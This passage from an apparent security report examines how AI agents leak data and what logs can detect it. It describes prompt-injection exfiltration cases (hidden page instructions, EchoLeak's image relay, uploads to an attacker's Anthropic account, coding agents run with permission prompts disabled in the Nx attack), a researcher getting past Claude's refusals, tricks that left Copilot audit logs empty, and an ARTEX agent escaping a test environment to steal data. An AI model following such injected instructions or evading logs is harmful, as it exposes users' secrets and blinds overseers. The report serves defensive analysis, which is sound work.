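| Approved services | Installing packages, storing files, calling the vendor's own functions | An uploaded file or a field in a request | AML.T0086 |
| Messages, tickets and repositories | Answering customers, reporting bugs, submitting code | The text, an attachment or a code change | AML.T0086 |

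AML.T0086 requires an adversary, so it doesn't cover the assistant that sends Volono Labs too much of the meeting notes, even though the data leaves through the same email tool. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, lists the technique but doesn't yet link it to any artifacts, meaning the files, processes or traffic that a defender could watch.

### The model provider

Unless a company runs the model on its own machines, the provider receives everything that enters the context. The agent's software usually resends the whole context at every step, so a password the agent reads at the third step goes to the provider then and again in most later steps. An agent built on a hosted model can't work without this traffic, which is frequent, encrypted and often large.

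In the NordLayer case, the production passwords went to the same AI service, over the same connection, as the code the engineer wanted reviewed. The traffic differed from ordinary use only in its content, and its destination, account and timing were all normal.

An attacker who already has a program on the victim's computer can also hide commands to it, and often the results, in the normal traffic of an AI service, according to MITRE. It cites SesameOp, a backdoor described by Microsoft in November 2025 that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. MITRE classes this as command and control (the way an attacker directs a compromised machine) rather than exfiltration, but a channel that returns results can also return stolen files. At a company that uses OpenAI's services every day, the destination would look normal, but the program that opened the connection and the account it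 used would probably look unusual.

### Web requests and link previews

Agents fetch web pages to look up documentation, compare prices or check a claim. A page's address can carry text as well as a location. When someone searches for train times, for example, the search terms usually travel in the address, and the site's server can record them. An agent with a page-fetching tool can therefore send data out while appearing only to read. AML.T0086 describes tools capable of "write operations", so its readers can easily miss this route.

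Images can also leak data. An agent's reply may contain a link to an image, which many chat windows load without a click. If the agent has put private data in the image's address, the server that hosts the image receives that data. ATLAS lists this separately, as LLM Response Rendering. The user's chat software requests the image after the model has written its answer, so a record of the agent's tool calls might not include the request.

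Some assistants automatically fetch link previews, which often include metadata, descriptive text in the page's code that a human visitor never sees. An attacker can hide instructions in this metadata. Lan and colleagues call an attack through such a preview implicit prompt injection.

The *Silent Egress* experiment used an assistant that previewed web addresses and could make web requests. It ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. The user always asked it to summarise a web page. The researchers hid an instruction in the page's title, its metadata, its body or the text of a link. The assistant reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and the instruction told it to send a secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

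In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%, which the paper's abstract gives as about 0.89), the agent sent at least one request to the attacker's server. The hiding place made little difference when the agent sent the secret whole. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply was harmless and gave the user the summary they had asked for, so checking only the reply would have missed the leak.

The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. Lan and colleagues conclude that network traffic is a high-fidelity signal of an attack, but the control runs only weakly support this. The researchers counted only requests to the attacker's server, which a harmless page gives an agent no reason to contact. A company monitoring its traffic doesn't know in advance which server belongs to the attacker, and has to pick out the bad request from all the others the agent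 makes.

Splitting the secret made each request less revealing, since a four-character piece can pass for telemetry, the routine usage data that programs send to their makers. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Part of this drop came from runs in which the agent never contacted the attacker. It made contact in 238 of 240 runs when it had to send the secret whole, but in only 185 of 240 when it had to split it, probably because a small model struggles to follow longer instructions. Counting only runs that made contact, the share still fell from about 97% to about 34%.

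There is also a problem with how the 73% figure is defined. Sensitive data should appear in the first three requests at least as often as in the first one, but for split secrets the reported figure for three requests is lower, at 15.8%. Splitting plausibly makes a leak harder to recognise, since a quarter of a key looks less like a key, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The experiment can't show how often deployed agents leak data. It tested one small model, and the researchers placed the secrets directly in the context, so the agent never had to find them. The standing instructions explained how to call tools but contained no security rules, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge favours the attacker. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because they used simple attack text and because more capable models might follow hidden instructions more reliably. Anthropic's *How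 we contain Claude across products* reports much lower rates for a more capable model. On a public benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Those are a developer's figures for its own model, but the gap is too wide to apply the 88% to current systems.

### Defences in the prompt and on the network

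Lan and colleagues also compared several defences, with 30 runs for each. Every run used the same attack, in which the instruction was in the body of the page, the agent reached the page directly, and the secret went out whole to a server clearly outside the company.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction never to obey web content | 67% | 67% |
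| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" or "token" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Prompt-layer defences are meant to make the model ignore the hostile text. They helped somewhat, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded with both in place. The tags had no effect by themselves, and the difference between 67% and 57% is only three runs. Network-layer defences block the request after the model has made it. The allowlist of four domains stopped every attempt, although the agent tried to send the secret in every run.

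This is good evidence that blocking doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but weaker evidence about the particular rules. Any working allowlist will stop a request to a domain that isn't on it, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked. The rules against suspicious addresses blocked, among other things, any address with the word "collect" in its path. The paper's sample attack uses that word, but an attacker could choose another.

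The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret, and something other than the filters probably changed between conditions. The word filter caught an attempt in 23% of runs, and Lan and colleagues suggest that in the others the model may have encoded or reformatted the secret. But a secret that got past the filter this way should have reached the attacker, and none did. The other filter measured entropy, which is high when the characters in a text are varied and hard to predict, as they are in most keys. The agent made no attempts in that condition. Lan and colleagues explain that the model avoids random-looking text when such a filter is active, but the model has no obvious way to know about a filter that inspects requests after it has written them. The sample key in the paper would also score about 3.8 bits per character, just under the filter's threshold of 4.

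The paper says that splitting a secret defeats simple data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing data for sensitive material. That is likely, since the entropy filter ignored values of ten characters or fewer, but the comparison didn't test it because none of these runs split the secret.

A company could instead ask users to approve every request. Lan and colleagues argue that this removes much of the benefit of having an agent, and that users can't tell a real connectivity check from a fake one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The high approval rate isn't alarming in itself, because most requests are presumably harmless.

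Prompt-layer defences have even less evidence of an attack when the attacker's instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like a list of routine set-up steps, but one step was to read the cloud credentials on the computer and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. It is normal for a real user to make a request and for an agent to read a configuration file during set-up, but the outside address was unusual. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment, such as egress controls and restrictions on which files it can read, would have stopped the leak.

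### Services already on the allowlist

An allowlist does little against an attacker who can use one of the permitted services. Agents need these services to install software, store documents and call the vendor's own systems. Lan and colleagues name several weaknesses, including trusted sites that an attacker has compromised and open redirects, which are pages on a trusted site that forward a visitor to any address.

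EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker use a permitted service as a relay for data. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, published its account in June 2025. Copilot answers questions by searching a user's mail, files and chats. The attacker sent the victim an email worded as though for a human reader, which helped it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. The victim didn't have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search could bring the email into the context, and the hidden instructions told Copilot to put sensitive material from that context into the address of an image.

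Microsoft had two more protections. Copilot removed links and images that pointed to outside sites, but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser could load images only from an approved list of domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the request and the data in it to the attacker's server.

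From the victim's side, the EchoLeak attack looked like a browser loading an image from a Microsoft domain while someone read a Copilot answer, which happens all the time. The image's address was unusual because it contained a second address, outside Microsoft, with text from the victim's documents attached. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it to steal data.

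In the Claude Cowork case, the attacker needed no relay, because the permitted service could store the stolen files itself. Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. The user gives it a folder, and it runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Cowork allows outgoing traffic only to listed domains, which *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes as a protection against this kind of theft. One of the listed domains was api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's services, including the Files API, which stores uploaded files.

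Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, described the weakness in October 2025, before Cowork existed, in the code-running feature of the Claude chat assistant. Despite its name, the default network setting, "Package managers only", also permitted connections to Anthropic's own domains. Hidden instructions in a document could make Claude save private data to a file and upload it with the attacker's API key. An API key identifies the account behind a request, so the file went into the attacker's account. Claude sometimes refused, apparently because it flagged a visible key in the document as suspicious, but Rehberger found a way around that.

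Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, on the grounds that it concerned model safety. On 30 October the company said that this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope.

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, and two days later the security vendor PromptArmor showed that the same method worked there. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and adds a Word file disguised as a skill, with instructions in tiny white text. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder, the agent uploads a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account, without asking the user for approval.

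PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after reading a malicious integration guide. Each was a single demonstration by a company that sells protection against such attacks, so they show that the leak was possible but not how often it would succeed. In *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, The Decoder asks whether Anthropic gave security enough attention, given that it built Cowork in about a week and a half. The speed can't be the whole explanation, since Rehberger had reported the weakness months earlier.

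The upload went to the wrong account but otherwise matched ordinary use. It sent a file to Anthropic over an encrypted connection, using the Files API for its intended purpose. A network monitor that checked only the domain couldn't have detected the wrong account. Anthropic's servers could identify the account from the key, but according to Anthropic they couldn't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program, and it is normal for account holders to upload files to their own accounts. Only the virtual machine had the information needed to detect the mismatch, because it had received the session's credentials.

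Anthropic's eventual fix uses that information. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that the company acknowledged the risk in January and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic later explained that a proxy, a program that traffic must pass through, now sits inside the virtual machine and accepts requests to Anthropic's domain only if they carry the token issued to that session, so it blocks requests with an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address on the agent's behalf, a trick similar to the relay in EchoLeak.

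This closes the route PromptArmor demonstrated, if the proxy works as Anthropic says. InfoQ (2026) also reports the fix, but relies on Anthropic's account and adds no independent test. The change resembles Rehberger's October recommendation to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic describes the change only for Cowork and doesn't say whether the chat assistant's code-running feature, where Rehberger found the problem, received the same protection.

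The fix also covers only Anthropic's domain. Rehberger warned that other entries on the original allowlist might allow similar attacks. The list included GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files, and a check on Anthropic's session tokens does not stop uploads there. Anthropic now regards an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, because permitting a domain permits every function the agent can reach through it.

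### Messages, tickets and code repositories

Many people use agents to write to others. A support agent answers a customer's ticket, an office assistant emails a summary, and a coding agent submits changes to a repository. MITRE lists emails, edited documents, updated customer records, and images or videos that the agent generates among the ways data can leave.

In these cases, the agent often doesn't contact the final recipient directly. It passes a message to the company's mail service, which delivers it, or it edits a shared document that an outsider opens the next day. Traffic from the agent's computer goes only to a familiar service. Whether the action is a leak depends on who can read the result, which is determined by an address field, a sharing setting or the membership of a channel. In the meeting with Volono Labs, even the recipients were correct, and the leak consisted of a few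 extra lines.

Agents can also be among the readers. After the exercise with the cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. A message meant for colleagues can enter an agent's context this way, and that agent may have quite different tools for passing it on.

In the August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, stolen data left through a code repository. According to the Nx team, attackers obtained the project's publishing token and released malicious versions of its packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The packages contained a script that ran automatically when a developer installed them.

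The script searched for credentials such as GitHub and npm tokens. It also checked whether the developer had installed the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it ran them with their permission prompts switched off and instructed them to list files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then used the developer's GitHub token to create a public repository in the developer's account and uploaded what it had found in encoded form, so the attackers or anyone else could download it. Unlike EchoLeak and the Cowork demonstration, this attack stole credentials from real developers.

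The coding agents only searched for files, and ordinary code did the uploading, so the leak could have happened without them. But they saved the attackers from writing a search for every kind of secret on every kind of computer. They were also already on the developer's computer, with the developer's access and a working connection to a model.

Several features of the attack matched ordinary development work. Coding agents routinely read many files and send text to their providers, and developers create GitHub repositories with their own tokens. But an installation script doesn't normally start a coding agent, especially not with its permission checks disabled. The new repositories were also easy to spot once someone looked, because they had similar names and contained a file of encoded text.

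A check like the one Anthropic added to Cowork would not have stopped the upload in the Nx attack. In the Cowork demonstration, the files went to a stranger's account on a permitted service, whereas the Nx attack used a service and an account that were both part of the developer's normal work. The data was exposed because the repository was set to public.

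## What each log records, and when a leak looks like ordinary work

Whether an agent's leak looks like normal traffic, as security companies often warn, depends on which log is checked. During the Nx attack, a record of network connections would have shown a developer's computer contacting GitHub, as it probably did every day. GitHub's own records would have shown a new public repository. Most companies have several records of the same agent session, kept by different systems for different purposes, and a leak that leaves no trace in one may be obvious in another.

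### Three questions that people confuse

Someone who calls an agent's activity indistinguishable may mean that the log doesn't show whether the agent or its user acted. They may mean it doesn't show whether the agent leaked something or did its job. Or they may mean that an intruder with the agent's stolen token would leave the same record as the agent.

A log can be enough to answer one of these questions but not the others. If a company labels everything its agents do "agent", an investigator can separate the agents' activity from the employees'. But the same label appears when an agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person, and when a thief calls a service with the agent's token.

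### Agent or user

An agent that works through an employee's login usually appears in a service's log under the employee's name. Some services record more, such as Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and keys in Microsoft's cloud. It logs the time of each request, the vault, and the caller's network address and identity. Microsoft says this identity can be a user, a service principal (an account that belongs to an application) or a user combined with an application. The combined form shows that a program acted with an employee's access. Many ordinary programs do that too, so a company also needs a list of which applications are agents.

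When Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log should contain a CopilotInteraction record instead of the FileAccessed record that a person would leave by opening the file. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, from Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring, defends this design on the grounds that the user never opened the file directly. But an investigator who doesn't know about the design, and searches only for FileAccessed records to find out who has read a salary file, will miss everyone who asked Copilot about it instead of opening it.

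Security software on a user's computer keeps an endpoint log of the programs that run. Microsoft has published search queries for OpenClaw that show what such a log contains: the time, the device, the account, the program, its full command line and the program that started it. One query looks for OpenClaw starting a shell or a download tool such as curl. If the user types the same command by hand, a different program starts it, so the log distinguishes the two even when both run under the same account. But the queries identify OpenClaw by name, so they would probably miss a renamed copy.

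Pace can also reveal an agent. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) recommends that companies measure how often people normally log in to Notion, Slack and GitHub, because agents that control a browser work at a different pace. It gives no error rates, and a developer could slow an agent down. The method is also less useful at a company whose own agents already use those services, since activity at a machine's pace may be normal there.

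### The same task, done correctly and leaked

You can know that an agent acted without knowing whether it leaked anything. In this invented example, a support agent at an internet provider runs on a company server under its own account. An employee asks it to summarise the open tickets of a customer, Ana Ruiz, and email her the summary.

In the correct session, the agent opens the customer's record and her three tickets, then sends her a summary. In the leaking session, it opens the same record and tickets but sends the summary to the email address in the latest ticket, which belongs to her landlord, who had arranged an engineer's visit. The agent also includes her phone number, her date of birth and a note about missed payments.

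| Log | Correct session | Leaking session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity log | The agent's account signs in from the company's server with a valid token | The same | None |
| Service audit log: tickets | The account opens one customer record and three tickets | The same | None |
| Service audit log: mail | The account sends one message to Ana Ruiz, with a time and subject | The account sends one message to the landlord, with a time and subject | The recipient |
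| Endpoint log | The agent's program connects to the model provider, the ticket system and the mail service | The same | None |
| Network metadata | Encrypted connections to three familiar hosts, including a 2,100-byte upload to the mail service | The same hosts, with a 2,400-byte upload to the mail service | 300 bytes |
| Agent trace | Each tool call with its arguments and results, including the full message | The same calls, with a different message | The recipient and the three extra fields |

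The 300 bytes are almost useless as a warning, because a customer with four tickets instead of three would also need a longer email. The recipient is a better clue, but the company has written to this landlord before, so his address isn't new. An investigator can't tell that he is the wrong recipient without knowing whose tickets the agent had just read, which the other audit log records.

Of the logs in the table, only the trace contains the extra fields. A trace that keeps only metadata (the names and times of tool calls) and not the content they sent would show the same calls in both sessions. A company might also find the text in an archive of its outgoing mail. If a vendor runs the agent, the company may have no endpoint log and may have to ask the vendor for the trace.

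Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes compliance records, stored in the user's mailbox, from which Copilot customers can retrieve the list of files Copilot consulted and its full response in encoded form. The list alone can mislead, because it may include files that Copilot opened briefly during a search but didn't use. To learn what Copilot told the user, an investigator has to decode the response.

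Even a complete trace may not show whether a message was a leak. Ana Ruiz could have asked the company to deal with her landlord about the tickets, which would make it appropriate to send him the summary, but not her payment history. If she asked by phone, the agent's session has no record of the request.

### A limit on every detector

The example compares only two sessions. A detector has to classify thousands, and harmless sessions differ from one another, so we need to compare the share of harmless sessions that produce each kind of record with the share of leaking sessions that do. The total variation distance between the two groups is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when no kind of record occurs in both groups.

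A detector's true-positive rate is the share of leaking sessions it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. For any detector that reads only the log in question, the difference between the two rates can't exceed the total variation distance.

To see why, let p(x) be the share of harmless sessions that leave the record x in the log, and let q(x) be the share of leaking sessions that do. Let f(x) be the probability that the detector flags x, and let Σ stand for a sum over all possible records.

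true-positive rate − false-positive rate = Σ f(x) × [q(x) − p(x)]

≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)], counting only records where q(x) > p(x), = total variation distance

The first line holds because each rate is the sum, over all records, of the record's share times the chance that the detector flags it. In the second line, f(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when the detector flags every record that is more common among leaks and flags nothing else. Those positive differences add up to the total variation distance because each set of shares sums to 1, so the positive and negative differences have totals of equal size.

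Suppose a network log records only whether a session's uploads were small, medium or large. These shares are also invented.

| Size class | Harmless sessions | Leaking sessions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

The positive differences add up to 0.10, so if the company tolerates false alarms on 1% of harmless sessions, a detector that reads only this log can catch at most 11% of leaks.

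In this case, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 1.5% of leaks, far below 11%. Large uploads are the best evidence of a leak, but flagging all of them would set off alarms on 10% of harmless sessions, so the detector can flag only one in ten, picked at random. The gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate reaches the full ten percentage points only when the detector flags every medium and large upload, which catches 40% of leaks and sets off alarms on 30% of harmless sessions. The total variation distance is therefore only an upper bound on that gap, and a detector at a low false-positive rate may do far worse.

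A leak is indistinguishable from harmless work in a given log when the distance is 0, and every detector using that log then flags harmless and leaking sessions at the same rate. When the distance is small, leaks are hard to find however sophisticated the detector is. A company that replaced simple rules with a better statistical model would still face the same limit on detection, and would have to collect different information to raise it.

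Applying the bound to a real log is harder, because nobody knows the true shares. A company can estimate what harmless sessions look like from its own history, as long as its agents' work doesn't change much, but it usually has very few leaks to learn from. An attacker can also reduce the distance, for example by keeping uploads small.

The bound also depends on how much activity the detector analyzes at once. In the NordLayer case, the coding assistant sent the same passwords to its provider in ten sessions. If ten independent sessions all leak, each with a distance of 0.10, the distance for the whole group can be as high as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. This is again an upper limit, but it shows why a detector that analyzes sessions together may find leaks it would miss by analyzing them separately.

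### What an extra field can add

Adding a field to a log can raise the total variation distance but never lower it, because a detector can ignore the new field and achieve any combination of true-positive and false-positive rates it could before. Removing a field can reduce the distance, since records that differed only in that field become identical and differences between harmless and leaking sessions may cancel out.

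Two logs can together settle whether an agent leaked data, even when each is useless alone. Suppose the internet provider's agent has just two customers, each with half of the sessions. In harmless sessions it emails each customer their own summary, and in leaking sessions it emails them the other customer's. Whether or not the agent leaked, the ticket log shows it opening each customer's record in half the sessions, and the mail log shows half the messages going to each customer, so the distance is 0 in both logs. When an investigator joins the logs by session, the customer and recipient always match in harmless sessions and never match in leaking ones, which raises the distance to 1.

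Real companies also write to couriers, landlords and lawyers about their customers, so the combined log would separate leaks from ordinary work less clearly. Joining the logs requires a session number or reliable timestamps to link each email to the record the agent had read.

The rule applies to the best possible detector, but an actual detector can get worse when it receives more fields. One trained on a small number of leaks may treat a coincidental detail, such as the day of the week they occurred, as a warning sign. Another drawback of more detailed logs is that a trace with full content stores an extra copy of the sensitive data.

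### The missing Copilot records

All of this assumes that the system writes the records it should. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving the expected entry in the audit log. He then found that he could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. According to Pistachio, this worked on any file, including files the user had never accessed through Copilot.

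In one published account, Pistachio calls the resulting log empty, while in the other, Office 365 for IT Pros describes an audit event that didn't capture the file's name. Either way, an investigator could not have learned from this log which file Copilot had read. A departing employee could have used the trick to collect documents. The researcher came across the gap while testing how his company's product handled audit records, and he concluded that ordinary users must sometimes have caused it by accident.

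Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the problem about a year earlier. Microsoft told Pistachio that it would complete a fix on 17 August 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but said it would not issue a CVE (a public reference number for a security flaw) and had no plans to notify customers.

Office 365 for IT Pros, an independent guide for administrators, tested the fix that month by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record named the files that Copilot had reviewed. This was only one test, but it used the same method that had previously kept file names out of the record, so the gap appears to be closed for new sessions. Logs from before the fix may still lack entries, and customers can't easily tell which ones.

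### The missing Copilot Studio records

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a different gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) lists four administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation said the audit log would record but that were missing in tests from late August 2025:

| Action with no record | Why an investigator would want it |
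|---|---|
| Changing how users authenticate to an agent | Someone may have opened the agent to anonymous users |
| Changing the agent's App Insights settings | Someone may have switched off the recording of conversations |
| Sharing the agent | Colleagues may have gained access they shouldn't have |
| Publishing a new version | Any of these changes may have taken effect |

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have combined these actions by removing the login requirement, turning off the recording of conversations, publishing the edited agent, and then questioning it from outside the company. The conversation would have left no CopilotInteraction record either, because Microsoft logs those only for logged-in users. Datadog showed that this was possible but doesn't report that anyone did it.

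Microsoft corrected the logging after Datadog's report, and all four actions produced records when Datadog tested them again in October 2025. By 13 November, the changes to authentication and App Insights had stopped producing records reliably. Those records would reveal someone exposing an agent and hiding the conversations that followed. Microsoft planned another fix for January 2026, after which Datadog saw one of the two records appear some of the time. On 2 March, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Both records were still inconsistent in Datadog's tests when it published its findings on 10 March.

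An investigator can partly fill the gap with other logs. Sign-in and general activity records show who was using Copilot Studio at a given time, which narrows the list of people who could have changed an agent, but they don't show what anyone changed.

### Stolen Drift tokens

The August 2025 thefts through Salesloft Drift are a good test of the claim that stolen tokens produce normal-looking traffic. Customers had connected Drift, an AI chat tool, to Salesforce so it could store sales enquiries there. Google's threat intelligence team investigated the thefts and reported that they ran from about 8 August until at least 18 August, and that the attacker searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys.

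The tokens were valid, so the attacker's requests appeared under Drift's own connection. A log that recorded only which application had connected and whether Salesforce had accepted its token could not have distinguished the attacker's requests from Drift's.

Google's report nevertheless lists several clues in fuller logs. Some requests came from exit nodes of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and a commercial chat service has no obvious reason to use it. The requests also carried unusual user-agent strings, the short text a program sends to identify itself to a server. One described a tool for fetching data from multiple organisations. The attacker counted the records in important tables and then exported them in bulk, whereas a chat tool normally needs to look up or add only a few contacts at a time. The attacker later deleted some of the query jobs, but the underlying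 logs remained.

Customers could search their logs for the addresses and user-agent strings Google listed only after Google had published them. To notice the theft earlier, a customer needed to know which addresses Drift normally used and how much data it normally read. That was probably feasible, because Drift did a narrow job and a company could learn its usual pattern. An intruder would be harder to detect if they used a general office agent that reads different files every day.

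Microsoft adds a similar condition, saying that misuse of an agent's credentials often resembles legitimate automation "unless strong monitoring and logging controls are in place."

### When the intruder is also an agent

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for leaked application secrets. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An operator sets a goal, and a group of agents plans and carries out the attack. With the leaked secrets, agents could sign in as the applications and act inside the companies that used those applications.

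In the best-known case, an agent found an application's secret on GitHub, signed in to Microsoft's identity service as that application, and began taking data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after the search started. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this is the time for one case, not an average. Press reports disagree about the software involved. Help Net Security places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

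The Help Net Security article, which presents GitGuardian's views, argues that a valid credential produces a valid sign-in and that the traffic then looks like an application doing its job. That is accurate for a sign-in log. But the article also reports that a batch of the agent's Key Vault requests failed because they used the wrong API version, and that the agent succeeded with the correct one about 28 seconds later. An established application normally has its API version fixed in its code, so a sudden run of version errors under its identity would be unusual, although a faulty software update could also cause one. A defender who noticed the errors would have had less than half a minute to block the agent before it corrected them.

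A larger attack in October 2026 used stolen credentials belonging to cloud applications from ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service companies. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to try to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. The group also guessed passwords for 327 accounts, which produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones. The application credentials avoided those failed logins because they were valid and needed no user to log in.

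The sign-ins with valid credentials had a clear pattern when viewed together. The agents made more than 200 of them in under four minutes, from one range of network addresses. The security firm Huntress saw them move through organisations in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which indicated a script working through a list. A single customer would have seen only a known backup application signing in, perhaps from an unfamiliar address. Microsoft and Huntress could see the pattern because they had records from many customers, another example of how joining logs can make malicious activity easier to distinguish from harmless activity.

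Some organisations did have a strong clue of their own. In one, the compromised backup application added itself to the most powerful administrator role, which a backup application rarely has a legitimate reason to do. Microsoft's security software has a specific alert for this action, although the attacker was already inside by then.

ARTEX is noisy by default. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft advises defenders to look for bursts of varied requests, rapid retries and quick moves from one stage of an attack to the next. The framework can also leave its own user-agent strings in a log. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's technical analysis, lists two, one beginning with "artex-enrich" and the other with "norma".

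Attackers can easily change some of these clues, and Microsoft reports that they already vary their network addresses and user-agent strings. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who worked from inside one victim's cloud, so that attacks on others came from a legitimate company's addresses. Speed is harder to give up, since an agent that waits between requests loses much of its advantage over a human attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Google both say that current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, and both either expect later ones to be stealthier or consider it possible.

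The known cases probably make stolen credentials look easier to detect than they are. Microsoft, Google and Huntress can describe only attacks that someone noticed. An intruder who copied an application's usual addresses, pace and queries would be less likely to appear in their reports.

Noisy activity can go unnoticed too. In November 2026 the developer platform WorkOS confirmed that an agent had broken into an internal sales application and retrieved customer data. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the agent had escaped from a test environment where a security researcher was running the ARTEX framework, so the theft was unintended. The researcher deleted the data. WorkOS acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the agent's requests, even though ARTEX does nothing to hide them.

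## Why harmless agents set off alarms, and what rare leaks do to precision

An intruder is easier to miss on computers where harmless agents trigger the same alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches the processes on a computer for signs of attack, partly by using behavioural rules that each describe something intruders often do, such as decrypting saved passwords. Coding agents now set off some of these rules in the course of ordinary work.

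### A week of alerts at Sophos

The main figures on this come from Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of Windows computers that run the company's security software. For seven days in June 2026, Sophos recorded which rules went off because of a coding agent or a program it had started. It counted machines instead of alerts, so one agent repeating an action all day didn't inflate the totals. Blocking rules stop the action, and silent rules only record it.

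| Activity | Share of blocking-rule hits | Share of silent-rule hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Below 10% |
| Execution (running code in ways attackers do) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Programs that few other computers run | 4.1% | Not given |
| Evasion (avoiding security software) | Below 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | Below 4.1% | 34.0% |

The silent rules cover a wider range of behaviour. Sophos attributes their hits to agents that contact network services, start other programs and write command lines that resemble an attacker's. None of the unfamiliar programs Sophos examined appeared malicious.

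Sophos doesn't give the number of machines, but the percentages suggest it was small. Four rules made up the credential-access hits, with shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, which match 20, 17, 6 and 4 machines out of 47. The three largest shares for blocking rules match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Multiples of these numbers, or other much larger counts, could give the same percentages, so the match doesn't prove the sample was this small.

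### Decrypting the browser's data

The credential rule that fired most often detects programs decrypting data that a browser has stored. In one example, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular pack of skills for coding agents. GStack's browsing skill, which gives the agent a browser to control, ran a PowerShell command that decrypted sensitive browser data, probably so the agent could use websites where the user had already logged in.

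Windows encrypts this data with a key tied to the user's login. This stops other users of the computer from reading it, but any program running under the user's account can use Windows to decrypt it. Agents usually run under that account, and so does malware that the user has opened by mistake.

*Credentials from Password Stores* (2020), an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of intruders' methods, lists dozens of malware families and hacking groups that take passwords from browsers. It advises defenders to look for programs other than the browser that read the stored credentials and then call the Windows decryption function. The GStack skill's behavior closely resembles this pattern.

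Sophos considers the session almost certainly harmless but still says the rule correctly blocked it. That is reasonable because the endpoint record shows the decryption but not what the agent will do with the result. The same command could supply cookies to the agent's own browser or to an attacker.

### Trying a second download tool

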